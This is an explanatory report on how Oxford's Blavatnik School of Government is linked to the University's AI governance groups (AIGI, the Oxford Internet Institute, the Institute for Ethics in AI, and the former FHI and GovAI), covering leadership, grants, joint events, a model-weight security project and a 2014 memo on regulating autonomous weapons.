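# The Blavatnik School of Government and Oxford's AI Governance Research Groups

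## What are the Blavatnik School and Oxford's AI governance groups, and where do they sit in the University?

The Blavatnik School of Government (the School) is the University of Oxford's school of public policy. It teaches people who work in government or want to, and its staff research how governments can work better. Several other groups at Oxford study AI governance, meaning the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), the Oxford Internet Institute (OII) and the Institute for Ethics in AI are all active parts of the University. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research group on large-scale risks, ran from 2005 to 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI and is now an independent organisation; its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) has sections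 on its finances and advisory board.

Some researchers hold titles in more than one of these bodies. This may reflect a relationship between the institutions or only one person holding several posts, depending a good deal on how Oxford arranges its departments and programmes.

### The School

Council, the University's main executive body, made the School's founding regulations on 25 June 2010. Under the regulations, which the University publishes as *Blavatnik School of Government* (2010), the businessman Len Blavatnik and a trust associated with him agreed to give £29 million directly over ten years, "in addition to other donations". The usual figure for the 2010 gift is £75 million, which appears in the donor's own account, the Blavatnik Family Foundation's *Blavatnik School of Government*. The two sums need not conflict, since the £29 million covers only the direct donation, but the regulations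 do not itemise the rest.

The donor's side kept a limited formal role through the Blavatnik School of Government Foundation. Council needs the foundation's written approval to appoint the Dean, which the foundation may not unreasonably withhold, and its consent to amend the regulations. Academic direction and daily management belong "entirely and exclusively" to the University, so apparently the University alone chooses research partners, in AI or any other field.

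The School's stated aims were first to teach and then to do research that complemented the teaching. It admitted 38 students to its Master of Public Policy in 2012, and according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Improving government worldwide*, it now takes about 120 a year, along with five doctoral students. The students come from 50 to 70 countries each year, and some are already senior officials. The menu on the Blavatnik School of Government's *Digital, Cyber and AI* page also lists a research master's degree, executive programmes and online courses. Ngaire Woods, the founding dean, still signs as Dean in the School's 2025–26 annual report, *Leading at a time of uncertainty* (2026). The School has had its own building on Woodstock Road since 2015.

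The Blavatnik School is formally a department of the University of Oxford. Oxford groups its departments and faculties into four academic divisions, and the University's *Council Regulations 16 of 2002* (2002) lists the School among the fourteen entries under the Social Sciences Division. The divisions take the day-to-day decisions on finance and planning, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII Governance Overview*.

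### The three AI groups

AIGI is the youngest. The Oxford Martin School, an Oxford institute separate from the Blavatnik School, hosts interdisciplinary research programmes on global problems. It announced AIGI on 4 September 2023, together with programmes on critical metals and climate policy. According to its announcement, *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero* (2023), AIGI was to anticipate the risks of AI and help decision-makers regulate it.

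Robert Trager, a specialist in international relations, was probably AIGI's first head, though the evidence dates from slightly after the launch and does not rule out some other arrangement in the opening months. Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2024), an article on the summit of November 2023, gives him the title of Director. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter* (2025) still referred to "Our Director, Robert Trager" in March 2025. By January 2026, he shared the lead with Michael Osborne, a specialist in machine learning, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026). Osborne also appears as Maike Osborne on the School's programme page.

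The OII is much older. The University founded it as a full department in 2001, after a proposal by Andrew Graham, who was about to become Master of Balliol College, and the MP Derek Wyatt. The software entrepreneur Stephanie Shirley paid for its establishment, with some matching money from the public funding council for English universities, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our History*. It started in a Balliol property at 1 St Giles and later expanded into two more houses on the same street. The department has its own advisory board and changes its leaders about every three years. Scott A. Hale took over as Director from Victoria Nash in January 2026, as the Oxford Internet Institute (2025) had announced.

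The Institute for Ethics in AI grew out of a £150 million gift to Oxford from Stephen Schwarzman, who runs the investment firm Blackstone. The University announced the gift in June 2019, and the philosopher John Tasioulas became the Institute's first Director in October 2020. According to the Philosophy Faculty's *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University’s Institute for Ethics in AI*, the Institute was to be part of that faculty, with premises in the new Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities. One of its first research fellows, Carina Prunkl, came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

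The current head is Edward Harcourt, also a philosopher. The Institute for Ethics in AI first appointed Harcourt as interim Director for twelve months, according to its announcement *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director*. The word "Interim" was still in Harcourt's profile there in April 2026, but was no longer in the *Institute team* list by August.

| Body | Start | Head in 2026 | Host | Status |
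|---|---|---|---|---|
| The School | 2010; first students in 2012 | Ngaire Woods, Dean | Social Sciences Division | Department with its own founding regulations |
| AIGI | September 2023 | Robert Trager and Michael Osborne, Co-Directors | Oxford Martin School | Research programme |
| OII | 2001 | Scott A. Hale, Director | Social Sciences Division | Department |
| Institute for Ethics in AI | Announced 2019; first Director 2020 | Edward Harcourt, Director | Faculty of Philosophy, in the Humanities Division | Institute within a faculty |

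All four are legally part of the University of Oxford, which the preface to its statutes describes as a lay corporation. The University is also an exempt charity, which means the Charity Commission does not register or directly regulate it. An agreement between the School and the OII would therefore be internal, while one between the School and GovAI would now be with an outside organisation and more likely to produce a contract.

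The Oxford Martin School's position is less clear. The University of Oxford's public list, *Divisions and Departments*, puts it under Social Sciences with the Blavatnik School and the OII, but it is not among the fourteen entries in the Council regulations. The public list also includes a science park and the Voltaire Foundation, so being on it does not make the Oxford Martin School a department. For practical purposes, AIGI, the OII and the Blavatnik School are in the same division, and the Institute for Ethics in AI is in a different one.

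### How an Oxford Martin School programme works

AIGI's place in the Oxford Martin School affects how to read its leaders' titles, because the School usually invites Oxford academics to propose programmes rather than designing one and hiring someone to run it. The School's *Opportunities for research funding* describes the round that closed in February 2026, in which applicants submitted outlines of no more than two pages. A Management Committee picks a few outlines, asks for full proposals, and decides in the summer so that work can start in the autumn. In 2025 the committee chose four programmes from more than 60 ideas (Oxford Martin School, 2025).

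The money is meant to start work that ordinary research funders would find too risky. The 2026 terms offered between £250,000 and £1 million over two to five years, only for research inside Oxford, and applicants had to explain how the work would continue once the funding ended. AIGI has since found more money from outside. In March 2025 the funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £4,251,555 over four years for a programme in technical AI governance, meaning technical research that supports governance, such as ways to test AI systems. The grant, listed in Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*, is more than four times the maximum the Oxford Martin School offered a new programme in 2026.

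The head of such a programme usually has a post elsewhere because of the eligibility rules. Every applicant in 2026 needed a permanent contract, or an Oxford contract that would outlast the research. The Oxford Martin School expected to pay for between 5 and 20 per cent of each applicant's time. At least 80 per cent of the applicant's salary therefore had to come from another source, and in most cases a department was already paying it. Each application also had to include people from more than one department.

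These terms date from after AIGI's launch. The call closest to the launch came three months later, in December 2023, when the Oxford Martin School (2023) required directors to have a permanent contract or a senior fellowship longer than the project. A year later, the School's *Research funding* (2024) repeated this wording, gave 20 per cent as the "ideal amount" for a lead director, and described applications as "usually" having directors from several departments. AIGI's founders may have applied under somewhat different rules, but these calls give no sign that the rules changed sharply just before 2023.

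A member of the School's staff who directs an Oxford Martin programme is therefore using the scheme as its designers intended. The head of their department presumably has to agree to release their time, but that is a weak form of institutional consent, well short of a decision by two bodies to work together.

### Kinds of tie and the evidence for them

The most common tie, and the easiest to find, is a dual affiliation, where one person holds titles in two bodies, whether or not those bodies have an agreement with each other. A staff profile or the author line of a paper is enough to establish it. For example, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists Robert Trager under both the School and GovAI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile page, *Robert Trager*, gives his titles at those two bodies and at the Initiative itself (AIGI).

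A joint appointment is a single post that two bodies share. The University of Oxford's *Joint appointment procedures* cover posts shared by a department and a college. The two first agree on the broad field of the post and on a combined selection committee, normally of seven people. The committee draws up joint criteria, interviews the candidates and recommends one. The University's divisional board and the college's governing body then consider the recommendation separately, and each issues its own contract. If the department and college cannot agree on the process, even with mediation, they do not fill the vacancy as a joint post.

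These rules do not strictly apply when two Oxford departments share a post, because both have the same employer. Still, neither department can make a joint appointment alone, and an advertisement, a set of job particulars or a contract should record what they agreed. On the Institute for Ethics in AI's staff list, associate professor Ekaterina Hertog's title includes the words "joint with the Oxford Internet Institute". The same list places Ignacio Cofone's professorship at both the Faculty of Law and the Institute, without the word "joint". Cofone's post may well be joint too, and the job particulars would show whether it is.

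A dual affiliation is weaker evidence of a link between two bodies than a joint appointment is. A department can employ a researcher, and a research programme can later give the same researcher a title, without the two having to discuss it. If the researcher leaves Oxford, the link ends. A joint post can outlast its holder, and the two bodies then have to decide together whether to fill it again.

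Dual affiliations still have some value as evidence. Someone who divides the week between two offices may carry more ideas between them than someone who holds a joint post but neglects half of it. But working contact has to be shown by what the person did in each place. Titles are a poor guide to this, partly because people use them loosely. One entry on Oxford's events calendar, OxTalks' *Dr Robert Trager*, lists him as "Blavatnik School of Government", while another, for a talk arranged by an AIGI organiser, lists him only as "University of Oxford".

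An award record that lists both bodies, or investigators from both, would be evidence of a shared grant. The Good Ventures record is good evidence that AIGI has the money, but the formal recipient is the University of Oxford, as would be natural for a grant to almost any department. The record therefore doesn't show whether another part of Oxford has a share.

A publication co-written by one person from the School and another from AIGI is evidence that the School and AIGI worked together. In the paper by Ho and colleagues, however, Trager alone accounts for both the School and GovAI affiliations, so the paper is a second record of a dual affiliation, not additional evidence of collaboration between those two bodies.

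The organiser and host show which group an event belongs to, and OxTalks lists them in separate fields. In October 2023 Brianna Rosen of the School organised an online discussion of the coming AI safety summit, and Trager was among the speakers. The OxTalks entry is good evidence that someone at the School put on the event, but a speaker's second job does not make that other employer a co-host.

Shared teaching should be the easiest tie to prove, since a course that two bodies run together will normally name both in its handbook or regulations. A public statement can also prove a tie. In the spring of 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative announced that it was starting its technical AI governance programme "in collaboration with the Department of Engineering Science", with plans to support four to eight doctoral students a year. The announcement comes from only one partner, but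 it names the other and describes something they are doing together as institutions.

The absence of such a document is little evidence that no partnership exists, because university web pages go out of date and many internal arrangements are never posted online. The Oxford Internet Institute's governance page, for example, still lists Philip Howard as Director, although two people have held the post since.

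## How is the School linked to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative?

The clearest link between the School and AIGI is Robert Trager, who co-directs AIGI and is a Senior Research Fellow at the School. He also co-leads a School research project on protecting advanced AI systems from theft. Beyond that, the two have shared a few authors and speakers. AIGI's closest partner among Oxford's departments appears to be Engineering Science.

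### Robert Trager's posts

Trager came to Oxford from the University of California, Los Angeles, where he was Professor of Political Science. He had also held faculty positions at Yale and was Assistant Director for Research at the Burkle Center for International Relations from 2017 to 2021. According to his profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he specialises in the international governance of new technologies, in diplomacy and in the design of institutions.

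The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* lists research on how countries could harmonise their rules for civilian AI, and on what companies that rent out computing power could contribute to regulation. The Initiative's researchers are also studying how states could verify that others are keeping to an agreement on AI. A public policy school could house this work just as well. At the Blavatnik School, Roxana Radu, Associate Professor of Digital Technologies and Public Policy, specialises in a related field and wrote a book on internet governance.

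Trager's third post is International Governance Lead at GovAI. The Blavatnik School of Government (2023) listed all three of his titles in its October 2023 notice for an online panel. That notice already lists him as "Co-Director" of AIGI, so the shared leadership may go back to AIGI's first weeks. Colleagues have still continued to call him simply "Director", as in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

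It is harder to tell how active Trager's fellowship at the School is now. In August 2026, the School's digital and AI topic page listed seven people, including Radu but not Trager. The list is presumably a selection, since it has a link to "all people" beside it, so his absence doesn't show that the fellowship has ended. At most, it suggests that the School does not present him as one of its main contacts on AI. His AIGI profile still lists the fellowship, above publications that include a memo from July 2026. This is some evidence that the post continues, though a website can add publications automatically without anyone updating the biography. A current staff record or letter of appointment would settle the matter.

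### Affiliations on papers

Trager's listed affiliation changes from paper to paper. Ho and colleagues (2023) list him under the School and GovAI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) lists him under the "AI Governance Institute, Uni. of Oxford", probably a slip for AIGI, and omits the School. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (April 2025) lists both the School and AIGI.

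The fourth example is a policy memo on the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) lists only AIGI next to Trager's name and mentions his School fellowship in a biography at the end. It lists two affiliations for three of the other authors, so it could have listed the School too. But AIGI published the memo, and it would be natural for its co-director to appear under AIGI alone.

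The School appears in some of these author lines and not in others within two years, but nothing else suggests that Trager left it and returned. The differences probably reflect who published each paper and who filled in the form, so the lines are not a reliable way to date his posts.

The summit memo is better evidence of collaboration because Radu is also one of its authors, so the School's connection to this AIGI publication does not depend on Trager holding two titles. The memo recommends that the summits keep their focus on the most capable AI systems, with a core group of leading AI countries and companies in one track and wider participation in another. It also proposes annual summits with a smaller meeting in between, and a small permanent team to carry work over from one host country to the next.

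How much Radu contributed is unclear. The memo has thirty authors, and Velasco and colleagues do not list Radu among the nine "main" ones. They also warn that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation. The author line gives Radu's affiliation only as the University of Oxford, and the School is mentioned only in the biographies. The memo shows that a School academic other than Trager took part in AIGI's work, though perhaps only by commenting on a draft.

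### The AI security project

The School's project concerns the theft of model weights. An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists largely of numbers, called weights, which its developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. The finished weights hold most of what the model has learned. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but a thief only has to copy the weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's permission and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

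The more capable a model is, the more harm its theft could do. *After Mythos*, a 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino on US national security policy, cites Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic judged too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill in cyber operations. Keeping such a model private protects the public only as long as nobody steals its weights.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, sets out what protection would involve. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. It also defines five levels of security and suggests preliminary benchmarks, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the company of one co-author.

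AI companies have to carry out most of this protection because they control the servers, code and staff. But they have reasons to do too little. A company pays for its own security, while much of the harm from a theft could fall on other people, and strict access controls can slow its researchers while a less careful competitor moves ahead. Few companies could hold off a determined foreign intelligence service alone. Governments know more about such attackers and can set the same requirements for every developer. But officials usually don't know what a given measure would cost a company, and a badly designed rule could waste money and time without stopping a serious attack. A later RAND report covers what both the US government and developers can do to strengthen the industry's security.

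The School's researchers take RAND's five levels as their starting point. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Oxford Programme for Cyber and Technology Policy* sets them three tasks:

- to estimate what it would cost to reach the security levels;
- to examine which incentives and working practices inside AI companies help or hinder that;
- to determine how far governments should intervene, and in what form.

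Voluntary commitments may be enough to reach a level of security if the cost estimates show that it is cheap. An expensive level is harder to reach this way, because a company that paid for it would be at a disadvantage to competitors that did not.

The team is due to finish with a report that gives policymakers a blueprint. As of August 2026, the School's topic page did not list such a report, and the newest publication there was an October 2025 brief on legal accountability for cyber operations. This is not a sign of trouble, because the two-year project may well run into 2027. The School was already describing it when it announced its cyber and technology programme, which held its launch event in March 2025. *After Mythos* covers a related subject, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published it, and there is little basis for treating it as the project's output.

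Since the project began, the problem has also grown to include protecting the know-how behind AI systems. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the earlier framework to this know-how, which is harder to guard than model weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads. Someone can give part of it away in a short conversation. A plan to protect only the weights would leave out much of what a rival might want to steal.

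### Who leads the project

The Blavatnik School of Government names three co-leads. Ciaran Martin is a Professor of Practice at the School and was the founding Chief Executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Brianna Rosen, who co-wrote *After Mythos*, was then a Senior Research Associate at the School and had earlier worked on national security in the US government. The third is Trager, and the School lists both his School fellowship and his AIGI post.

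Open Philanthropy, which funds the project, names only Rosen and Martin as its leaders. The difference may mean very little, since the funder's description is a single sentence and Trager may have joined after Rosen and Martin applied. It could also mean that Rosen and Martin run the project while Trager mainly advises. The School's description of its cyber programme slightly supports that reading, since the School lists Martin and Rosen as the programme's co-directors, and Trager and Radu among the faculty who support its wider research.

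At least one researcher at the School works directly on the subject. Benjamin Etheridge, a research associate in the School's cyber programme, focuses on protecting frontier models from theft and misuse (Blavatnik School of Government, *Benjamin Etheridge*). Etheridge is also writing a doctorate on how people attack AI systems and how to defend them, a topic that would fit easily into AIGI's technical programme.

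Even so, neither the School nor Open Philanthropy describes AIGI as a partner in the project. The School says AIGI's co-director is helping to lead School research. This is a stronger tie than the fellowship alone because it involves a specific project with School colleagues, but it does not commit AIGI to anything.

### The two grants

Open Philanthropy has funded both the School and AIGI. Its grant for the School's security project is far smaller than the one Good Ventures records for AIGI's technical programme.

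| | School's AI security project | AIGI's technical AI governance programme |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $264,666 | $5,423,018 |
| Length | Two years | Four years |
| Average per year | About $132,000 | About $1,356,000 |
| Leaders or host named by the funder | Brianna Rosen and Ciaran Martin, at the School | AIGI |

AIGI's grant is worth roughly ten times as much per year as the School's. At the exchange rate used for AIGI's grant, the School's project receives about £104,000 a year. The University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Law (AI Governance Initiative)* (2026) offered a salary of up to £47,779 for a full-time researcher at AIGI. The School's grant would cover two salaries at that level, with little left for pension contributions or overheads.

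The School's grant pays for one study and its report, while AIGI's supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. Doctoral students need several years of funding, which accounts for some of the gap between the grants. The figures cover only these two awards, so they don't measure either organisation's total spending on AI.

Open Philanthropy recommended the awards separately and for separate purposes, so they are not a shared grant either. The University may still have moved money between the School and AIGI, for instance to pay for some of Trager's time.

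### Events

On 26 October 2023, the School and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society co-hosted a panel on the upcoming AI safety summit. Rosen moderated, and the speakers were Martin, Radu, Trager and Julie Owono, a Berkman Klein affiliate and member of the Oversight Board that reviews content decisions at Meta. AIGI, then about seven weeks old, featured only in Trager's title.

The School later named Rosen, Martin, Radu and Trager, the same four people from the panel, in connection with its cyber programme. Trager's fellowship therefore seems to have involved repeated work with the same colleagues, at least from late 2023 to early 2025.

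The researcher mixer on 16 October 2024 was an AIGI event, organised by AIGI's Nikki Sun and held in the Oxford Martin School's lecture theatre. The University of Oxford's events calendar lists Trager as both host and speaker, under the Blavatnik School's name. This isn't evidence that the School hosted the mixer, since the University left the School out of its listing for an AIGI seminar he hosted two days earlier.

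The mixer brought several Oxford groups together. Its speakers included AIGI's Michael Osborne, the machine learning researcher Yarin Gal, and Ben Bucknall, who was then at GovAI. Trager is the only speaker from the School listed on the calendar.

AIGI's own list of events, *Past Events*, supports the same conclusion. It covers nine events between February 2024 and November 2025, all held at the Oxford Martin School, two of them also with an online audience. AIGI is the only host listed. Owono, who had taken part in the School's panel two years before, spoke at one of the events in June 2025. Trager or another School colleague may have made the introduction, but Owono is prominent enough for AIGI to have found without help.

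However, the list omits several meetings described in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025), including a two-day summit in Oxford on the reliability of AI agents, held with the industry group MLCommons. AIGI also held meetings in New Delhi, with Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation, and in Shanghai, with co-hosts including Tsinghua University and the Oxford China Policy Lab. The newsletter does not mention the School as a co-host of any of these. Because AIGI names its partners, this makes it a little less likely that the School co-hosted a major AIGI event in 2025, though a small seminar could easily have gone unrecorded.

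The School's topic page, as of August 2026, and the Oxford Martin School's news about AIGI, as of November, mention no joint event that year. Trager's best-documented public appearance of the year was at Evidence Week in Westminster, where researchers meet members of Parliament. He spoke as AIGI's director about whether the UK could count on access to the most advanced AI systems.

### AIGI and Engineering Science

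AIGI's relationship with the Department of Engineering Science is much easier to document. Fazl Barez, AIGI's Technical Director, and Trager are the principal investigators of the department's Technical Safety & Governance Lab. Of the twelve people the lab listed in 2026, at least five also had a role at AIGI: Barez, Trager, the postdoctoral researcher Isaac Friend, and the doctoral students Lucas Irwin and Ben Bucknall. Bucknall had by then left the GovAI post he held at the time of the mixer.

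Barez also taught the first AIGI course, "AI Safety and Alignment", in the Department of Engineering Science. According to AIGI's autumn newsletter, the course drew a larger audience than expected, and seven new doctoral students joined AIGI's technical governance programme, near the top of its planned range. Engineering Science also publicises AIGI's work, and the department's website carried the report of Trager's visit to Parliament (University of Oxford, 2026).

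Some of this again depends on people who hold two titles. If Barez and Trager both left, the lab might not survive. But the students would still need supervisors and a department to award their places, and Open Philanthropy's grant runs for four years, so AIGI and Engineering Science would have to agree what to do next. If Trager gave up his School fellowship, Martin and Rosen could probably finish the security project without any decision by AIGI.

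The difference is partly due to the subject. Research on how to test AI systems, or on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached an answer, needs people trained in machine learning, and an engineering department has them. AIGI's work on summits and international agreements is closer to what the School does. A few academics can do this work with little money and no laboratory, so the School and AIGI could cooperate on it for years without a formal agreement.

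## What linked the School to the Future of Humanity Institute and GovAI, and what remains?

The School had few links with FHI. The clearest is a 2014 policy memo on autonomous weapons, which Tom Simpson of the School wrote with Vincent Müller, a philosopher who had worked with FHI. The School's main link to GovAI today is Robert Trager, who works for both. FHI and GovAI both developed in the Faculty of Philosophy, which is in a different division of the University from the School, and this probably explains some of the distance.

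### FHI and GovAI in the Faculty of Philosophy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, the entrepreneur whose gift also created what is now the Oxford Martin School. FHI's researchers studied threats to human survival, the ethics of enhancing human abilities and, increasingly, AI. FHI's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), is the institute's own account of its history. Anders Sandberg, who had worked there since 2006, wrote it as FHI was closing.

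FHI grew from a few researchers to around 40 staff, and in its later years most of its researchers were not philosophers. The Faculty still controlled its hiring and money. According to Sandberg, senior appointments from other disciplines were nearly impossible to arrange. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million in 2018, but much of it stayed unspent because the Faculty had little capacity to hire and later froze hiring. One small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after the funder and the University had both approved it.

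AI governance became the work of a separate FHI team under Allan Dafoe, who studied the international politics of AI. GovAI traces its origins to a research group at Yale in 2016 and an Oxford programme in 2017. Dafoe founded GovAI itself in 2018, and his team became the largest in FHI. A public policy school could have housed such a team, but it developed among philosophers because FHI was already at Oxford.

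GovAI left the University in 2021, and the two organisations explain this differently. Sandberg says it left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" that the Faculty had imposed. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* gives a more specific reason. The AI company DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior job, and the University said he could not hold both posts. GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his status at the University. GovAI also expected less administration outside the University, so the accounts are compatible, but its own probably better explains the timing.

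GovAI is now an American nonprofit with a British subsidiary. None of the four directors on GovAI's *Team* page comes from the School.

### The closure of FHI

The Faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020. In late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining staff contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg describes the final years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy".

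The University's public explanation was much shorter. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that "we regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research", and that after such a review the University had decided to close FHI, whose "important contribution" it recognised. Bostrom told the journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), that the reason the University gave him was a lack of capacity to manage FHI. The Faculty's chair declined to comment, so most of the detail comes from people who had worked at FHI.

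Some of them also blame FHI. Sandberg admits that it put too little effort into its relationship with the Faculty and several times misjudged how other parts of the University would take its messages. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator who is now a GovAI director, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough adds that the Global Priorities Institute, a comparable group in the same Faculty, was still open in November 2024. So the Faculty's rules alone probably don't explain the closure.

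The University also suspended Bostrom in 2023 while it investigated a racist email he wrote in 1996. It concluded that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the University told him that the email had no bearing on the closure.

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy still supported AI research during the freeze on FHI, launching the Institute for Ethics in AI in February 2021. The University also submitted FHI's AI research, under Philosophy, to that year's national research assessment.

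Before FHI closed, its senior staff considered joining a college, moving to Physics or leaving Oxford. Ough does not mention the School among these options. The School might have suited the governance researchers, but GovAI had already left, and much of FHI's remaining work had little to do with public policy.

### The 2014 memo on autonomous weapons

The Blavatnik School of Government's *Killer Robots* (2014) is a four-page memo subtitled "Regulate, don't ban". Simpson, a former Royal Marines officer, and Müller, a former conscientious objector, wrote it for a United Nations meeting in Geneva that November. Governments there were discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. The memo is the oldest publication on the School's digital and AI topic page.

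Müller was then Professor of Philosophy at ACT/Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, according to the memo's note on its authors. The Blavatnik School announced the memo as the work of "the Blavatnik School's Dr Tom Simpson and Prof Vincent Müller", which could wrongly suggest that both worked there. Sandberg calls Müller "a key member of the FHI team" and says Müller joined because of a programme on future technology, which the Oxford Martin School funded from 2012 to 2014. Sandberg does not say when Müller left, so it is unclear whether Müller still had a role at FHI when the memo came out.

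The memo is good evidence that a School academic worked with someone close to FHI, but poor evidence that the two institutions worked together. It does not mention FHI, and the School notes that it does not necessarily share the views in it.

Simpson and Müller begin with the lives such weapons could save. They argue that, other things being equal, failing to develop a machine that can take a soldier's place is negligent in the same way as sending infantry out without body armour. They then ask who is responsible when the machine kills civilians. They model their answer on medicine, where a public body tests and licenses a drug despite its known side effects, and a doctor who follows the guidelines is not to blame for those effects.

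Regulation is necessary because a country at war has little incentive to build weapons that spare foreign civilians. It gains by protecting its own soldiers, while those civilians suffer much of the harm if the weapons fire too readily. Simpson and Müller therefore want international and national bodies to set technical standards and license the weapons. They would also extend war crimes law to manufacturers who distribute weapons that fail the standards.

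A weapon would get a licence only if it did better than humans at telling combatants from civilians and at keeping harm to civilians in proportion to the military aim. Even then, armies could let it kill autonomously only for a compelling military reason, since a remotely operated weapon protects soldiers just as well and leaves the decision to a person. Combat too fast for humans, swarms too large for them to control, and unreliable communications would count as compelling reasons. The limit is weaker than it first appears, because armies would most want autonomy in these situations.

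### The objection and the reply

Campaigners for a ban wanted a person to control every attack. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, calls for a legal obligation to keep individual attacks under "meaningful human control". A licence would not meet that obligation, because officials would approve a type of weapon in advance and nobody would have to judge each attack.

Simpson and Müller thought the most important moral argument for a ban came from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its designers built it to act in ways they could not predict, its commander did not choose the target, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. Sparrow concludes that nobody is responsible, and that weapons that regularly kill in this way cannot be used in a just war.

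In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) reply with the example of child soldiers. A child may not be fully responsible for a killing, but the adults who armed the child are. Likewise, those who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon remain responsible for its unjust killings.

Simpson and Müller compare simpler autonomous weapons to bridges. Engineers must build a bridge to a required level of reliability, officials must inspect it, and users must respect its limits. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a sound bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame. They accept that some civilian deaths from autonomous weapons could likewise be nobody's fault. They then have to show that it is fair to expose civilians to this risk when the weapons mainly benefit the other side's soldiers.

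They do this with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a small risk of death.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

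Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes one million people five times less safe than if nobody had acted. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can be like G. The weapons are acceptable on this count only if a civilian's risk of unjust death from an army that includes them is lower than from an all-human army, and as low as technology allows.

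This is a strong reply to Sparrow, but it depends on r₂ being lower in practice, which Simpson and Müller do not claim to know. They call this a "deep and difficult question" and grant that the weapons might make countries too ready to go to war. Their argument does less to answer Article 36, because someone who thinks a person should decide each killing can accept that the machines would kill fewer civilians and still object. Simpson and Müller expect this kind of objection to fade as people get used to robots, but that wouldn't show that the objection is mistaken.

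Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, is more confident that the weapons would reduce suffering overall. He adds that a ban would be hard to write because autonomy is a matter of degree. In another small link to FHI, he thanks Stuart Armstrong, a researcher there, for comments on a draft of the chapter. Simpson defended regulation again, without Müller, in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, after a group of AI experts called for a ban.

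Other links between the School and FHI are hard to find. Sandberg names many partners, including a reinsurance company and a Cambridge research centre, but mentions neither the School nor the memo. *AI*, the case study that the University of Oxford submitted for Philosophy in the 2021 assessment, does not mention the School either, though there was little reason to include it in a Philosophy submission. Sandberg's omission is more informative because he covers FHI's policy work at length. It suggests that the School was not a major partner, but he warns that his history is incomplete, and a joint seminar or a shared student could easily be missing from it.

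### People who still connect the groups

Several people connect AIGI to GovAI or to the former FHI. Of those below, only Trager has a documented post at the School.

| Person | GovAI or FHI | AIGI | Link reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Trager | International Governance Lead, GovAI | Co-Director | The School and AIGI |
| Andrew Sutton | Affiliate, GovAI | Visiting Fellow | AIGI |
| Miro Pluckebaum | Programme Specialist, GovAI, in 2025 | Supports strategy and research management | AIGI |
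| Toby Ord | Former senior researcher, FHI | Senior Researcher | AIGI |
| Michael Osborne | Formerly among FHI's staff, by Sandberg's account | Co-Director | AIGI |

Trager seems to have brought his connection to GovAI with him when he moved from Los Angeles, so his role there is probably not left over from GovAI's years inside Oxford. He was on its core team, as head of strategic modelling, when it relaunched as a nonprofit. In March 2026, his GovAI profile still listed his Californian professorship as his only university post. Evidently GovAI either has little interest in advertising his Oxford posts or has not updated the page.

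Sutton, a former banker, leads work on AI and finance at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI). He studies how AI could cause parts of the financial system to fail and how investors could help reduce the risks. AIGI described Pluckebaum as a GovAI employee in November 2025, but GovAI's 2026 team list does not include Pluckebaum, who may no longer work there.

These people could introduce School researchers to GovAI, as any colleague might, but a post at AIGI does not make someone part of the School.

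### Whether AIGI succeeded FHI

The Oxford Martin School announced AIGI in September 2023, more than seven months before FHI closed and probably before the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts. AIGI's founders did not start it in response to the closure, although they may have seen a gap because FHI had been shrinking since 2020.

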